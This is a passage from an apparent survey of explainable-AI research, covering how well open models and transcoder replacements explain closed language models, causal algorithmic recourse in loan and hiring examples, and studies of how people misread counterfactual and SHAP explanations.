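Prediction fidelity was also higher than attribution fidelity on the other benchmarks. WinoGrande consists of fill-in-the-blank questions with two options, ANLI of questions about whether one statement follows from another, and RACE of multiple-choice reading questions.

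| Benchmark | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI, three rounds | 0.443 to 0.531 | 0.265 to 0.308 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 |

These benchmarks also mix different answers, so the same inflation may affect them. For ANLI and RACE, which have more than two possible answers, the researchers used a generalization of $r^2$ whose values cannot be compared with the other $r^2$ values. They also had to fill in missing probabilities for the closed models, up to half of them for one model on ANLI.

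Attribution fidelity fell to 0.168 when single words, rather than sentences, were deleted from BoolQ prompts. It was just as low between open models, whose outputs don't vary from run to run, so noise isn't the reason. An open model would therefore tell us little about which words mattered to a closed one.

Deleting text is a crude way to test how it affects the output. Deleting the question removes the task rather than a piece of evidence, and a passage with text missing may be unlike anything the model normally receives. Shapley methods share this second problem. If two sentences both state the answer, deleting only one may not change the output. When the right answer is "false", it is often because the passage doesn't mention something, so there is no sentence to delete.

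Chlenski and colleagues also tried changing the prompt without deleting anything. They replaced the instructions for 400 ANLI questions with ten alternative versions and compared how the models' scores shifted. The average $r^2$ between models was 0.480 for the scores but 0.092 for the shifts. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company, it was 0.840 for the scores and 0.095 for the shifts. Models with similar answers again responded differently to the same change, although this test measures sensitivity to the wording of instructions rather than reliance on evidence.

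### When an open model is a good guide

The average is 0.451, but results differ greatly between questions. Chlenski and colleagues looked for questions on which Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, would be a reliable guide to GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. In the top third, the same sentence was the most influential for both models 82% of the time. Guessing would have found GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have found it 63% of the time. On the other questions, the two models matched only 47% of the time.

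Ranking the questions by Qwen's confidence didn't help, because a model can assign high confidence to an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence. The better ranking works mainly for "true" answers, which one sentence usually states outright.

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that stand-ins make explanations cheaper. LIME and SHAP may need 1,000 queries to explain one output, so explaining 50 outputs from GPT-4o would cost over $100. Liu and colleagues run these methods on a small, cheap model instead. They first test, on a sample of inputs, whether the small model's explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of explanations made from the large model. Then, for each new input, they use the small model's explanation only if both models give the same answer.

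Liu and colleagues report that the explanations achieved over 90% of the fidelity at 11% of the cost. The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the first check rejects small models that fall below 90%. But fidelity here means predicting how the large model responds to altered inputs, which is a better test of reasons than agreement on the original answers. The explanations also helped them shorten prompts for GPT-4o without worsening its performance.

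The second check excludes mistakes that only the large model makes, which may be the outputs an auditor most wants to explain. Chlenski and colleagues' results suggest that excluding them is wise. Even in the top third of questions, the two models' most influential sentences matched only 40–49% of the time when a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, compared with 66–80% when both made the same mistake.

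### Replacing part of a model with something readable

One might expect a stand-in built from a language model's internal activity to explain the model better than a separate model would. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between words, and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each word. The MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things.

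Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a project at the AI company Anthropic, replaced the MLPs with a more readable network called a cross-layer transcoder. It has millions of units, but only a few are active at any word, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "the word *digital*" or "a number ending in 6". (The researchers call the units "features", but they are internal components, not inputs.) Each unit reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Training minimizes

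$$\sum_k \big\|\hat y^{k} - y^{k}\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_k \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_i^{k}\|\,a_i^{k}\big)$$

where $y^k$ is the output of the original MLP in layer $k$ and $\hat y^k$ is the transcoder's imitation of it. The activity of unit $i$ in layer $k$ is $a_i^k$, and $W_i^k$ contains all the weights with which it writes to the layers. The researchers choose the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. The first sum rewards accurate imitation and the second penalizes activity, which keeps most units off. Neither measures whether the transcoder reaches $y^k$ by the same steps as the original.

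The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million units. When it replaced the model's MLPs, the most likely next token (a word or part of one) matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers also distort the input to later layers.

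Later replacements have matched the original model's outputs more often, though on different prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from its study of how models handle stored information. The researchers found no circuit for extracting information in that model, and the paper concludes that a poor replacement can't be the reason. But a replacement can match the outputs and still lack a circuit that the original has.

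To explain the original model's output on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the stand-in model match it exactly. They add back what the transcoder missed in each layer and fix the attention weights at their original values. Because these corrections guarantee the same output on that prompt, the stand-in's perfect fidelity is no evidence that it works the same way as the original. The same was true of the surrogate in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, which had perfect fidelity but used the wrong feature. The researchers then graph which units activate which others to produce the output, and treat the graph as a set of hypotheses about the original model.

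### Testing the graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues can test the hypotheses by changing the activity inside the original model. In one experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the units for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the units for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although by the same reasoning the last digit should have matched that of 6 + 6, giving 92.

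*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that an account drawn from a replacement model is primarily an account of the replacement. But it accepts that this kind of experiment is a partly independent check, because the altered answer comes from the original model. A replacement that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that did not appear.

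The experiments are less strict than they sound. Switching a unit off often had too little effect, so the researchers reversed its activity or pushed it even further. They usually altered units in groups and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed, so the tests can't detect effects that come from changing where the model attends. They point out that a direct link from one unit to another is almost certain to pass such a test because of how they calculate the link, so the real test is whether the effects further along the path appear.

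Across 20 prompts, one unit's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first unit off in the original model. The graphs are therefore informative, but any particular link could be wrong. When the researchers made the same small change in the replacement and original models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences then grew from layer to layer. Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often, but the directions of their effects were slightly less faithful.

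### The same output by a different computation

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can learn the wrong computation. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly the original model's neurons. Olah then repeated one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a unit that detected this list and produced the whole answer at once. The original model has no such unit, but the penalty on activity favours it because the transcoder can then handle the repeated list with one active unit instead of three.

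Suppose the unit calculates $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes $u$ to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list, $u$ is 1 and the answer is correct. If we lower the first number to 0.8 and no other unit is active, the original returns 0.8, 1 and 1, but the transcoder returns 0.8 three times. Someone who read the transcoder as an explanation would wrongly believe that the first input affects the original's second and third outputs.

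Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder on the effects of changes as well as on outputs. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\big\|J_{\text{original}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\big\|^2$$

This removed the memorizing unit from the toy model, but some of the remaining units were still slightly off. Olah warns that a transcoder could learn to satisfy the penalty artificially by using barely active units with large weights. A real model's Jacobian may also contain by-products of storing many concepts in the same neurons that would not be worth copying. He asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

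*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies a different error, in which the transcoder skips steps. The researchers built a small network to decide whether each of two pairs of true-or-false inputs contains one "true" and one "false". The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output using only units in the first layer, which wrote the final answer directly. Disabling the second layer's neuron would destroy the original network's answer, but the transcoder had no active unit in that layer.

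The training penalty encourages this shortcut. A unit that writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one has only twice the weight norm, since $\sqrt{4} = 2$, so letting an early unit write to many layers can incur a smaller penalty than activating new units in later ones.

The researchers found signs of the same problem in real language models. They compared cross-layer transcoders with simpler ones, each imitating a single layer, on a software licence passage that a model had memorized. Based on the single-layer transcoders, the model appeared to combine general grammar and memory to produce the next word, but based on the cross-layer one, it appeared to have simply looked the word up. Nobody knows which explanation is right, so this is weaker evidence than the result from the toy network.

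### Units that change when training is repeated

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) examined which parts of single-layer transcoders correspond to parts of the original model. It found that some transcoder units closely match an individual neuron in both what activates them and what they output. In the later layers of many models, these units account for around half of all activity.

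The researchers also retrained transcoders from different random starting points. In one transcoder with about a million units, some 11,500 units matched a neuron, and about 10,500 of those reappeared in another run, compared with only about 1% of the remaining units. Neuron-like units were far more likely to reappear, but Shabalin and Piotrowski go slightly too far in saying that only those units are stable, because about half of the 22,000 units that reappeared were not neuron-like.

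A unit that disappears in the next run isn't necessarily false, because two sets of units could divide up the same computation differently. A better test is to compare Jacobians, which measure how small changes in the input affect the output. The neuron-like units did best here too, accounting for most of the match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then built a replacement from the original neurons, keeping only the most active ones and training a simple linear correction to their combined output. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons without such a correction did worse than transcoders on every measure. With the correction, the neurons still reproduced the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but they kept the whole model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what a transcoder learns to imitate a layer therefore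 seems to make little difference to the model's predictions.

Transcoders still detect phrases that individual neurons don't. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers found the transcoder unit and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The transcoder unit responded to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron almost never did.

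## A loan applicant's safety deposit box: when a true explanation gives bad advice

An explanation can be right about a model and still be bad advice. Someone who acts on it changes things in the world, where one change often leads to others. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, illustrates the problem with a bank that grants a loan if

$$\text{income} + 5 \times \text{savings} > 225{,}000$$

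An applicant's savings depend on her income and on the money she first deposited:

$$\text{savings} = 0.3 \times \text{income} + \text{deposit}$$

Customers with savings of more than 1,000,000 also rent a safety deposit box at the bank. All of them qualify for loans, because their score (the left side of the first formula) is over 5 million.

### A box that only matters to the model

Suppose a loan-comparison website trains a model *f* on a bank's past decisions to forecast which applicants the bank will approve. Every box holder in the records got a loan, so *f* may learn to forecast approval for anyone with a box, regardless of their other details. An applicant with no box, an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 has a score of 200,000, and *f* forecasts a refusal. If an analyst changes only the box entry in her file, the forecast switches to approval. The box is therefore a model-level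 cause, and "you have no box" is a true explanation of the forecast. But if she rented a box, her score would still be 200,000 and the bank would still refuse her.

Beckers points out that "box holders get loans" is an anchor, the kind of if-then rule that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed. The rule holds for people who already have boxes, but not for someone who rents one because of the explanation.

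The example works because *f* only predicts the bank's decision. If the bank used *f* to make the decision, renting a box would get the applicant her loan without making her any more able to repay it.

Advice can also go wrong when it names a feature that the bank does use. If an analyst adds 10,000 to an applicant's income entry and leaves savings alone, the score rises by 10,000. But an applicant who gets a raise of 10,000 will also save 3,000 of it, which adds another 15,000, so her score rises by 25,000. The 10,000 figure correctly describes the effect of income in the formula, but it understates the effect of a raise.

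### What the applicant has to leave alone

Another applicant has an income of 50,000 and made a deposit of 25,000. Her savings are 40,000 and her score is 250,000, so she qualifies. If the bank tells her that her income and deposit are enough, she may conclude that she doesn't need so much in savings and spend 20,000 of it. Her score then falls to 150,000 and the bank refuses her. The bank would refuse her even if she spent only 5,000. Beckers thinks she would be right to be upset.

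What the bank told her was true in one sense of "enough". Beckers distinguishes three:

| Kind of sufficiency | When the loan is guaranteed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If nobody interferes with any other variable | An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 |
| Direct | Whatever happens to the other variables | Savings of 45,001 |
| Strong | If nobody interferes with certain named variables, whatever happens to the rest | An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000, if nobody interferes with savings |

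Savings of 45,001 contribute 225,005 to the score, so they are enough at any income. A condition like this can't mislead anyone, but it may be stricter than necessary. Beckers therefore prefers explanations based on strong sufficiency, which state what a person must leave unchanged. The bank could have told the applicant that her income and deposit were enough as long as she didn't draw on her savings.

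Leaving savings alone is different from keeping them at 40,000. If her income rises, her savings will normally rise too, and she would have to act to keep them fixed. Beckers proves that the three kinds of sufficiency coincide if no feature affects another. Many methods for generating advice rely on this assumption, although it is rarely true.

### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may be less interested in the reasons for the decision than in what would have changed it. A counterfactual explanation gives her an altered version of her file that the model would have approved. Researchers usually look for the approved file $x'$ that is closest to the real file $x$ by some measure of distance $d$:

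$$x^{\text{CF}} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{approve}$$

From here on, let *f* be the bank's own formula, which now makes the decisions automatically. The applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 is 25,000 points short. She would have qualified with savings of just over 30,000, or with an income of just over 100,000 and the same savings. If her savings rise with her income, an income of just over 85,000 is enough, because it would bring her savings to 28,000. But this advice fails if she spends her whole raise, since her score would then be only about 210,000. Beckers would add the condition that her savings continue to depend on her income as before.

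In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) argues that a counterfactual explanation always contains some genuine causal information about the model's output. He was responding to a review by Chou and colleagues, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which had left in doubt whether such explanations tell people what caused the output. Baron applies Woodward's account of causation to the model's inputs and reasons that a counterfactual explanation gives this information because it reports an intervention that changes the output. If the output changes only when income and marital status change together, the two are jointly a cause.

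This guarantee holds only if someone has run the altered file through *f* itself. The rejected law school applicant's target came from a surrogate and was wrong. The alteration should also include only necessary changes. If an analyst changes income and an irrelevant entry together, the decision will reverse even though only the income change matters. Searching for the closest approved file usually avoids this, because undoing an unnecessary change brings the file closer to the original.

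Baron finds no guarantee that the information is complete. In his example, Alex suspects that a bank refused him a loan because of his race. The bank could choose a distance measure that treats any change of race as larger than every other change. Its explanations would then mention only features such as income and debt, even if changing Alex's race alone would also have reversed the decision. Each explanation would be true, but Alex wouldn't learn that he had grounds to contest the refusal. Well-meant rules can have the same effect, since some methods suggest only changes that a person can make and so leave out race.

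Baron recommends supplementing these explanations with a systematic search for the inputs that cause the output. A complete search would be slow for large models, because 20 features can form more than a million groups.

### From edits to actions

In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera introduced the loan example that Beckers adapted. They argue that people seeking recourse need to know which actions to take, which an edited file doesn't show. Advice based on the closest approved file assumes that a person can make exactly those edits without affecting anything else, and that smaller edits take less effort.

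To predict what an action would do for a particular person, Karimi and colleagues use three steps. For the applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, they go like this:

1. Work out the part of her circumstances that the file doesn't show. Her income accounts for 22,500 of her savings, so the other 2,500 came from elsewhere.
2. Set her income to the new value, 85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on income. Her savings become 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000.

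A computer can then search for the action that leads to an approved file with the least effort. The closest approved file has 5,000 more in savings, but Karimi and colleagues calculate that a raise of 10,000 would take about half as much effort. They measure effort by comparing each change with the range of that feature in the data. A real applicant might still find it easier to save 5,000 than to get a raise.

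They prove that advice based on edits is generally guaranteed to work only if no other feature depends on the ones the person changes. They also prove that, if the causal model is correct, the action that takes the least effort never takes more effort than the edits.

Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice on a German credit dataset, for 50 people whom a model had classed as risky borrowers. Matching the closest approved file took 39% more effort on average than following their method's advice with a logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. For a 32-year-old man who had borrowed $1,938, the closest approved file was that of a man six years older. Their method advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less. However, they calculated effort from causal relationships that they had estimated by linear regression, so the comparison doesn't show what would have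 happened to real borrowers.

In the loan example, ignoring side effects makes the advice too demanding. It can also make the advice too weak, as Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show. In their example, a lender requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant earns 1 and spends 0.5, so an analyst who ignores side effects would tell her to earn another 0.5. But if she spends a share $\alpha$ of any raise, she needs a raise of

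$$\delta = \frac{0.5}{1 - \alpha}$$

If she spends half of each raise, she needs a raise of 1 to get the loan, and if she spends 80%, she needs a raise of 2.5. If she spends all of it, no raise will get her the loan.

### Changing the prediction or the outcome

An action can change a model's output without improving what the model is supposed to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops and get past the model, but she would be just as infectious. Karimi and colleagues' method might recommend the cough drops, because it looks for an action $a$ that makes approval by the model likely:

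$$P\big(f(X') = 1 \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)\big) \ge t$$

Here $X'$ is the person's file after the action and $t$ is the probability of success she wants. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup replace the model's output with the real outcome $Y'$:

$$P\big(Y' = 1 \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)\big) \ge t$$

This rules out the cough drops but allows vaccination. They argue that an institution that promises to honour the first kind of advice commits itself to wrong decisions. They also accept that fooling a model may be justified if the model does something morally questionable.

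People who want to contest a decision need a different explanation. A visitor who thinks the hospital shouldn't judge people by their coughs needs to know that its model uses coughs, even though telling the visitor to treat the cough would be bad advice.

Advice on how to fool a model may also stop working once enough people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an employer whose model favours software engineers with a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches people something, but anyone can run a program that adds activity to their GitHub account every day. If many rejected applicants do so, GitHub activity will become a poor sign of skill, and the employer's next model will learn this and reject them again.

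The researchers simulated this with a model of college admissions based on real data. They made it easier for applicants to change an effect of ability than a cause of it, so counterfactual explanations and Karimi and colleagues' method both recommended changing the effect. They then retrained the model on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had followed the advice. The acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80%. The rate didn't change among people who followed advice aimed at the real outcome.

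Even a change that really improves applicants' qualifications can stop getting them accepted. In another of König, Fokkema and colleagues' examples, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified. The employer's model accepts everyone with a degree and rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. If the rejected applicants get degrees, some of them become qualified, but only 18% are qualified in total, because as a group they are less able to work independently. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, only 43% of all degree holders in the data are qualified. A model trained on this data that accepts people with at least a 50% chance of being qualified will reject every applicant with a degree and GitHub activity, including those who would have been accepted before.

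In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study a lender that publishes a linear model, then retrains it on data from borrowers who have responded to its weights. To raise her score, a borrower might open credit card accounts she doesn't need. The paper proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if borrowers don't respond too strongly. In tests on credit data, accounting for causal effects produced models that gave people less reason to manipulate features with no effect on repayment. The method requires the lender to know how the features affect each other and repayment.

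### Reasons that leave nothing to change

Lenders often choose the reasons they give refused applicants by taking the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, call these "reasons without recourse" when changing the features can't reverse the decision. When a credit model refused one person, the four features with the highest SHAP scores included age, which she couldn't change, and credit utilization, which she couldn't change enough to reverse the decision. A change in her monthly income or in whether she had multiple credit lines could have reversed it, but neither feature was among the four.

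Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each feature by the share of possible changes to it that lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one. The number of loans therefore scores 2/3, while having a guarantor scores 1 and age scores 0. The score of 2/3 could still mislead her, because she would be refused if she paid off two of her three loans.

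Some applicants can't get approval whatever they change. In another example from Cheon and colleagues, the most accurate model rejects everyone aged 60 or over, however much they have saved. Telling a 65-year-old that her savings were too low could lead her to save more without any chance of approval. In such cases, they suggest withholding the usual explanation and alerting the developers or a regulator.

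### Why similar people may need opposite advice

Researchers often want feature attributions to be robust, meaning that a small change in a person's file causes only a small change in the explanation. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can both be robust and provide recourse for every model.

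In their definition, a person with features $x$ can change them by a distance of at most $\delta$. She is satisfied if she reaches a new set of features $y$ whose usefulness to her, $u(x, y)$, is at least $\tau$. The attribution $\varphi(x)$ provides recourse if it points towards such a $y$ whenever one exists:

$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0, \text{ with } \|y - x\| \le \delta \text{ and } u(x, y) \ge \tau$$

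Only the direction matters, so this is a lenient requirement. Robustness means that $\varphi$ is continuous.

The proof is easiest to see with one feature and the model $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose people can change $x$ by up to 2 and want to raise the output by at least 2. Increasing $x$ works for anyone at −0.5 or above. For example, moving from −0.5 to 1.5 raises the output from 0.25 to 2.25. Decreasing $x$ works for anyone at 0.5 or below. The attribution therefore has to be negative below −0.5 and positive above 0.5. Between these points it can have either sign but can't be zero, because everyone there can succeed and needs a direction. A continuous function can't get from negative to positive without passing through zero, so no attribution meets both requirements.

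The theorem states that a continuous model with this problem exists for any $\delta$ above zero and any $\tau$, under three mild conditions:

- The usefulness of a change depends only on the model's outputs before and after it.
- There is some output that would leave a person dissatisfied if it stayed the same but satisfied if it changed to some other value.
- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than $\delta$, and people can move along it.

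The theorem also covers people who can change only a few features, or can move only in certain directions.

Fokkema and colleagues give an example based on van Erven's attempts to get a Dutch rail card. A website accepts a photograph if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. If the two are equally bright, the photograph is rejected, and making the background either lighter or darker would help. For such a photograph, LIME, SHAP and two gradient methods all produced flat maps that didn't help the user fix it.

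Many models don't have this problem. If the set of approved files is convex, meaning that every file on the straight line between two approved files is also approved, each refused applicant has a single closest approved file, which shifts gradually as the applicant's own file changes. The attribution can therefore be robust and useful. The bank's formula meets this condition, and so does the simplified law school boundary. A model that refused everyone inside a circle and approved everyone outside it would have the problem, because people on opposite sides of the centre would need to move in opposite directions.

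Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over robustness, and suggest giving people all the directions that would work. Their theorem further weakens Babic and Cohen's charge of insincerity, because useful advice sometimes has to differ sharply between two nearly identical people.

### Advice without a full causal model

The bank example gives an exact formula for savings, but real lenders rarely have anything like it. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that if the features a person changes affect other features, recourse can't generally be guaranteed without the true equations, however much data a lender collects.

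Even a randomized trial may not show whether a budgeting course would help a particular applicant. Suppose that half of all people save regularly, whether or not they take the course. The course might have no effect on anyone, or it might turn every non-saver into a saver and every saver into a non-saver. In both cases, a trial would find that half of each group saves. But an applicant who doesn't save would gain nothing from the course in the first case and would become a saver in the second.

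Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore look for actions that will probably work. One method averages over many possible equations, and the other estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. Both still require a causal graph of the features.

Plečko and colleagues point out that a second application is a new event, so lenders can observe the same person before and after she acts. For example, a student who fails an exam and attends office hours before retaking it has the same ability, but may have slept better or worse. Records of many people's first and second attempts can show how much such hidden circumstances tend to persist, and Plečko and colleagues use these records to estimate how likely an action is to succeed.

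Even the causal graph may be uncertain. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, November 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose lender can't tell from its data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each assumption fails under the other. If the applicant changes both her savings and her debt to specified values, she gets the mortgage whichever assumption is true, but with slightly more effort.

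Beckers's direct sufficiency works for the same reason. The bank can calculate from its formula that savings of 45,001 are enough, without knowing how income affects savings. But the applicant, who has saved 25,000, would have to save another 20,001, when a raise of just over 10,000 might have been enough.

With many features, there may be no action that works under every plausible graph. Li and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated people and 20 features. When they required an action to work under every graph that fitted the data, they found advice for 341 people, and it succeeded for 251 of them (74%). When they relaxed the requirement, they found advice for 436 people, but it succeeded for only 184 (42%). Even the stricter advice failed about a quarter of the time, probably because the researchers also had to estimate the equations from data.

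A lender that knows nothing about these relationships can still calculate which edits to a file would reverse a decision. Without a causal model, such edits are mainly useful for auditing or debugging a system, according to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026).

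## What readers come to believe after seeing an explanation

An edit that reverses a decision only on paper does little harm if everyone who sees it understands its limits. But readers may wrongly believe that a feature affected the model's output, or that changing the feature would change the real outcome. A loan applicant who makes the second mistake might rent a safety deposit box because box holders get loans. Researchers have found evidence of both mistakes, but few studies have observed what people do afterwards.

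### Advice for a friend who wants a higher salary

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted to earn more. The researchers chose nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise pay. Others, such as an office plant, seem irrelevant, and renting a penthouse is more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one.

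A control group of 30 people heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system used the factors to predict salaries and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Tešić and Hahn made up these explanations for the experiment.

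For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more, and how confident they were. They also rated whether they would recommend it to Tom "with the hope of increasing his salary", which measured what they believed would change a real salary. The participants were not asked what they believed about the system itself.

People who saw explanations gave higher recommendation ratings than the control group or the AI group without explanations, and those two groups hardly differed from each other. Both AI groups expected a closer association between the factors and salary than the control group did, but explanations didn't significantly increase this expectation. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed beliefs about causes, not just about what predicts a high salary. Recommendations didn't differ significantly between groups for a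 degree or for working in the public or private sector, and the shift came from the other seven factors, including the office plant and the penthouse.

The effect was small. The reported effect size, $\eta^2$, is 0.03, which means that the groups account for about 3% of the variation in recommendation ratings. The standard formula gives this figure if each of the 93 × 9 = 837 ratings counts as a separate observation:

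$$\eta^2 = \frac{H - k + 1}{n - k} = \frac{27 - 3 + 1}{837 - 3} \approx 0.03$$

Here $H$ is the test statistic, $k$ is the number of groups, and $n$ is the number of ratings. If the other two groups answered alike, this is a gap of a little over a third of a standard deviation. For the seven factors where the explanations mattered, the same formula gives nearly 6%.

One person's nine ratings probably resemble each other, so the test's count of 837 ratings overstates the amount of independent evidence. With a rough correction for this, the result would remain significant unless the correlation between one person's ratings was above about 0.4.

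### What a warning changed

Tešić and Hahn then repeated the experiment with 271 people and showed half of them a note. For those who saw explanations, it said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary may not cause it, and that the explanations describe these correlations. The note appeared on its own page, and participants got a reminder before they answered the questions.

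Without the note, people who saw explanations again gave higher recommendation ratings than people who saw only the prediction. With the note, the explanation group's ratings were significantly lower and no longer differed significantly from the prediction-only group's. The note therefore removed most or all of the explanations' effect.

People who saw both the explanations and the note still gave higher ratings than the control groups, which had no AI. The prediction alone raised recommendations above the control group's, and the note made no significant difference to people who had seen only the prediction. It may also have hinted at the answers the researchers wanted, and the experiment doesn't show whether the note's effect would last without reminders.

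A general warning about correlation may not be enough to prevent mistakes about the model. In the bail experiment, every law student got such a warning, but many still took the absence of race from the rules as a reason to trust the model.

### Reading too much into an explanation of a model

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. For each explanation separately, they answered questions about the model, including some that could not be answered from that explanation.

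They usually read the displayed information correctly. When the answer wasn't there, they rarely noticed and worked one out from assumptions of their own:

| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | People, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | How changing a feature would affect the score | 4 |
| SHAP values | What the applicant should change | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most to the current score | 7 |
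| Counterfactual | Whether a feature's current value helped or hurt | 4 |
| Curves | Which features mattered most to the current score | 9 |
| Curves | How other applicants' scores would respond | 9 |

One participant reasoned that features with negative SHAP values must be too low and that the applicant should increase them. But a feature can have a negative SHAP value because it is already too high. All nine participants assumed that they could add up the effects shown on separate curves. Xuan and colleagues don't list this as a mistake, but the assumption fails whenever the effect of one feature depends on another.

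Showing participants more explanations did not reliably help. When they saw all three together, the right answers were available, but many kept using their favourite explanation for everything. One participant had ranked the features by their curves and then took the SHAP values as confirmation. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question also often did not correct the original misunderstanding.

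Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question and then provides one that can. In an online study of 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. This warning is more specific than the note about correlation because it addresses the inference a person is about to make.

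People's opinions of an explanation don't reliably show how well they understand the model. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* reports four experiments with 731 people, who saw an AI system's decisions on matters such as whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. They found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones such as "because you asked for a high amount". The counterfactuals improved the participants' own decisions but not their predictions of the system's decisions.

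Recent studies of counterfactual explanations have often measured something other than whether people make either mistake. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) asked 167 people to rate explanations on qualities such as how satisfying they were. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested people's understanding of a model and their trust in it, and did not confirm the benefits that earlier work had found for counterfactuals that give exact values instead of ranges.

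### Business researchers who explain the data

Researchers who use these tools also draw conclusions about the world from them. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME. The version of the study described here covers publications up to January 2026. They searched a database of business and economics research, added working papers, and stopped when they had 150 that made substantial use of either tool. A separate search of leading journals found 56 papers, some of which they already had. Human coders and GPT-5.2 classified the papers, and the researchers re-examined the papers whose classifications differed.

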